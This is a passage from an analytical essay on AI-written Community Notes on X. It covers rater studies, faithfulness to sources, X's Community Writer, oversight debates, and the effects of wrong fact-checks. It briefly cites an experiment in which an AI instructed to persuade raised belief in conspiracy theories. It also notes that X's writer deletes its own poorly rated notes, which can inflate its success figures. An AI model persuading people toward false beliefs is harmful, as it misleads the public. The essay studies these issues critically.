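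A high accuracy score doesn't rule out misleading framing. About half of the notes in the *JAMA* sample concerned adverse events, where a true statement about the average person can mislead someone at higher risk. People wrote all of these notes, well before X allowed AI writers. The study is good evidence that volunteers were usually right about vaccines, but not that notes written by language models are reliable.

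### How raters judge AI notes

The best evidence on AI notes comes from Li and Bakker, who tested their own writer on X. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. With ratings coded as 1, 0.5 or 0, their main model estimates the advantage of an AI note as:

0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*²

Here *f* is the rater's position on the algorithm's scale, which is negative on the left and positive on the right.

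| Rater's position | *f* | Estimated advantage of AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.5 | 0.100 |
| Center | 0 | 0.104 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0.013 |

For a centrist rater, the model predicts a rating of about 0.79 for a human note and 0.89 for an AI note. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated AI notes higher on average. But the advantage was small among right-leaning raters, and the predicted advantage turns negative beyond about *f* = 0.55.

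Health and medicine was among the topics where AI notes had the clearest advantage. Li and Bakker attribute this to the many authoritative sources on health, but they treat their comparison of topics as exploratory.

Raters slightly preferred the AI notes when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post. In 21,978 such comparisons, raters favored the AI note in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%, and the other 71.0% were ties. However, only 13.1% of AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this partly to timing, because their AI notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes.

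Purnell found the opposite for Helpful status. In the R Street Institute's study of 31,464 AI notes and 392,451 human notes, 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes became Helpful. Among notes that got a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated Helpful. Purnell compared all notes on all posts, whereas Li and Bakker compared notes on the posts their system had chosen. AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, which may make it easier for their notes to become Helpful.

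Raters can also select reasons for their ratings. The table shows how often they selected each reason, as a percentage of the ratings for which it was available.

| Reason | Li and Bakker: AI | Li and Bakker: human | Purnell: AI | Purnell: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2 | 51.2 | 59.2 | 53.6 |
| Incorrect | 24.0 | 22.6 | 31.9 | 31.6 |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8 | 26.5 | 25.3 | 25.5 |
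| Irrelevant sources | 15.9 | 15.9 | – | – |
| Missing key points | 38.4 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 49.3 |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4 | 22.3 | 21.2 | 33.3 |
| Note not needed | 36.6 | 25.7 | 50.6 | 42.4 |

The levels differ between the studies partly because Li and Bakker counted "somewhat helpful" ratings as critical and Purnell did not. In both studies, raters thought AI notes cited better sources and were less argumentative, but were more often unnecessary. Many of the unnecessary notes corrected jokes or opinions that the AI had taken literally.

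### What ratings show about faithfulness

Raters called AI notes "incorrect" about as often as human ones. In Li and Bakker's study, the difference (24.0% against 22.6%) was not statistically significant (p = 0.32). These percentages are shares of critical ratings, not of notes. In Purnell's figures, 31.8% of all ratings of AI notes were "not helpful", and 31.9% of those included the "incorrect" tag, so about 10% of all ratings called an AI note incorrect. For human notes, the figure is about 11%.

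This doesn't show that AI and human notes are equally faithful. A rater might choose "incorrect" because the note is false, because it misreports its source or because it contradicts the rater's politics. The tag for irrelevant sources is a closer measure of faithfulness, and the two kinds of note tied exactly on it. But a rater has to open the link to know that a source is irrelevant, and neither study recorded whether raters did.

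The "good sources" tag is easier to award from the name of the website alone. Li and Bakker checked the reputation of the cited sites with an outside rating service, which scored the AI writer's sources slightly higher for factual reporting (3.48 against 3.21 on a scale from 0 to 5). That supports the raters' impression of the sources, but because a model can misreport Reuters as easily as a blog, it is no evidence of how well the notes reported them.

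*The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) reports that as claims became harder to check, raters more often complained that notes were missing key points, but did not more often call the notes incorrect or criticize their sources. The paper's explanation is that evidence against difficult claims exists but is incomplete. Another possibility is that notes on difficult claims contain more errors and raters don't find them. The raters' tags can't distinguish between these explanations.

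None of these studies ran a direct test, in which raters would see the same post with either a faithful note or a version of that note altered to misreport its source. If the altered version got much lower ratings, raters would be a better safeguard than the 89 notes suggest.

### X's own writer learns from the raters

Any blind spot in the ratings matters more when developers use the ratings to build the note-writing system. Miller and colleagues, all members of X's Community Notes team, describe one such system, the Community Writer. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok trained further on what people previously found helpful. Another customized model, the Helpfulness Rejector, predicts whether a draft will reach Helpful status and discards drafts that seem unlikely to.

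Another filter compares each draft with up to 200 of the system's recent notes: 100 that became Helpful and 100 that raters rejected or that the system deleted because of their ratings. It blocks drafts that repeat a pattern from the rejected or deleted notes. A note that misreported a study would count as a success if raters approved it.

The Screenshot Rejector examines full-page screenshots of the cited pages, along with the post and its images or video frames. But it works only on posts with media, and the main task Miller and colleagues describe is checking whether the media on the cited page match those in the post. For example, a note that says a photo is old must link to a page that shows the same photo. Miller and colleagues don't describe a comparable check of whether a text note reports a medical paper correctly.

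In Purnell's data, the average AI note received 55 ratings and the average human note 81, so fewer people might have noticed an error in an AI note. The team judges the system by how few ratings it uses to produce Helpful notes, and by that measure it works very well. In June 2026 it produced about half of the Helpful notes with only 22% of all ratings. Purnell also counts low use of ratings as efficiency, and reports 304 ratings per Helpful AI note and 908 per Helpful human note.

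The Community Writer also deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail. A statistical model checks the ratings every 60 seconds and can delete a note after as few as three ratings. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers the share of notes that end up Not Helpful. The deletions could therefore inflate success rates that count only notes with a verdict, including Purnell's if X was already deleting notes this way during the months he studied.

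### Two positions on oversight

Miller and colleagues regard the raters as the "ultimate authority" and say the program was founded on the principle that users, not the platform or an AI, should be in control. Their co-author Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number of these notes on display. Purnell also considers the raters sufficient, and in arguing against state regulation of AI he describes the rating system as "already proven capable of evaluating" small developers' notes "without external oversight".

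There are good reasons for this view. One political side would find it difficult to manufacture approval from raters who usually disagree, and the algorithm and data are public. A required check would also give someone a veto, which the program was designed to avoid, and could delay notes that already arrive late. Miller and colleagues cite the *JAMA* study's 97% as evidence that the results are accurate.

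Most of the evidence for the raters measures only their approval. Purnell's success rate, for example, measures how often raters liked a note, so it can't prove that they evaluated it correctly. The *JAMA* study measured accuracy independently, but only for notes written by humans. Purnell also describes the most productive AI writers as small operators, "often individuals", which is hard to reconcile with his statement that outsiders can't determine who runs the accounts.

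Wu and colleagues call human verification of the retrieved evidence "a required safety layer" for health notes and discourage full automation, even though their fully automated notes scored best in their tests. They also warn that reviewers may trust a model too readily because it sounds authoritative. To counter this, they propose making reviewers inspect specific extracts from the sources instead of just approving a finished note.

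The practical objection to checking notes before publication is their volume. In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer submitted notes on roughly 40,000 posts, and about 3,600 of those posts got a Helpful note from it. If each check took five minutes, reviewing every note before submission would take about 120 hours of work a day. Reviewing only the notes that raters had approved, just before they went public, would take about 11 hours a day. These figures cover all topics, so a rule for health notes alone would require much less work.

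Checking notes after they have been rated but before they are published would keep inaccurate or misleading ones from the public, but it would not save the time raters had already spent on them. It is also unclear who would employ the reviewers. Renée DiResta already approves each of her bot's notes by hand, which works for one careful operator but not for a system that submits notes on 1,400 posts a day.

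A compromise would be to show raters the source sentences that support each claim alongside the note. Raters would still make the decision, and they could check the source in seconds. The extract could omit an important limitation, so this would catch unsupported claims better than misleading framing. Requiring some check of the evidence seems justified for health notes, because raters approve too many that misreport it.

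Purnell proposes using AI raters to help with the backlog. Developers would train several models on the ratings of people with different politics, and X would give the models' votes less weight than human votes. This could speed up verdicts, but models trained to imitate human raters would probably miss the same errors that humans miss. He also suggests sending raters first to notes by writers with high success rates. This has a similar weakness, because a writer can earn a high rate with notes that people like but never check.

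### When a wrong fact-check reaches readers

No experiment covered here measured the harm from a mistaken health note. The closest evidence comes from a study of political headlines. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw no fact-checks, while others saw checks written by humans or by ChatGPT 3.5. The table compares belief in each type of headline between participants who had to view ChatGPT's checks and those who saw none.

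| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Effect on belief, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | None reported |
| True | Unsure | 13 | None reported |
| True | False | 4 | −12.75 (−18.67 to −6.89) |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.12 (1.69 to 16.35) |
| False | False | 18 | None reported |

ChatGPT correctly labeled 90% of the false headlines as false, but its checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points.

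Belief in a true headline dropped when ChatGPT wrongly called it false, which is the closest parallel to a mistaken note. The result for unsure verdicts is weak evidence against cautious wording in notes, because it rests on two headlines and ChatGPT's unsure answers often said that something was possible but that it had no information. The wording "The study can't show that the pill caused the disorder" is cautious in a different way, because readers can learn from it what the evidence supports.

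That version of ChatGPT is now very old, so its error rate matters little. People's reactions to errors may have changed less. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports a study in which 705 Americans questioned chatbots about political headlines. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and were instructed to cite at least three sources. Participants rated their trust in each headline before and after the conversation.

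Correct answers moved trust in the right direction, even when the bot's politics differed from the participant's. But wrong and inconclusive answers also changed people's trust significantly. The bots included at least one citation in 95.6% of their first answers, and participants could hover over a citation to read a summary of the article. The citations evidently did not prevent the errors from affecting people's trust. Since no group received answers without citations, the experiment can't show whether the links made people trust the bots more.

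In earlier research described by He and colleagues, readers treated warning labels as quick cues and didn't investigate further. He and colleagues argue that a chatbot's explanation makes closer examination easier, even if the evidence it presents is wrong. A Community Note falls between a label and a conversation. It gives a reason and a link, but a reader who doesn't click the link can't tell whether the note reports its source accurately.

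A wrong note could also suppress a true post. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes raised by 103% the odds that users deleted their posts. Most of the notes in these studies were presumably correct, but if people react to mistaken notes in the same way, an accurate warning about a drug would lose much of its audience after receiving one.

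### Withdrawing or correcting a published note

A note's "Currently Rated Helpful" status is provisional. Contributors who find an error can rate the note "not helpful" and select a reason such as "incorrect" or "irrelevant sources". If enough contributors do so, the note can lose its status and disappear from public view. X tells users that its staff can't edit notes, so a reader who reports an error has to persuade the raters or the note's author.

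Authors can delete their own notes on X's website or app, and AI writers can do so through the API. But X's rules may discourage an AI operator from deleting a note rated Helpful, even after finding an error in it. An account's daily quota depends on its net success rate, and deleted notes still count toward the total. Suppose an account has 100 rated notes, of which 20 are Helpful and none are Not Helpful. Its 20% rate qualifies it for the maximum of 500 notes a day. If the operator deletes one Helpful note and that note no longer counts as a success, the rate falls to 19% and the account loses the maximum quota. X could remove this penalty by exempting deletions that correct an error.

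The Community Writer automatically deletes notes that raters dislike, so it would leave in place a persuasive note that misreports its source. It also tries to write a better note one hour and three hours after the original, but only if the original hasn't become Helpful.

As Miller and colleagues describe them, none of these steps involves rechecking a note's source once the note is public. If a journal retracts a paper or an agency changes its advice, the note stays up unless its author or the raters notice. A program could check the sources of visible health notes for retractions every week and alert the author and the raters. This would take little work because so few notes become Helpful.

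Collaborative Notes make revision easier because a post can have successive versions of a note. De and colleagues use X's own algorithm to score how helpful each version is. These scores can show whether a revision appealed to a wider range of raters, but not whether it corrected a misreported source.

Correcting people who have already read a wrong note is a separate problem. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. A later correction reversed the increase.

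Those were conversations with a model instructed to persuade, so the effects may be larger than those of a short note. The participants also received the correction directly, whereas someone who reads a mistaken note on X may never return to the post after raters remove the note. X would have to send a correction to everyone who had seen it.
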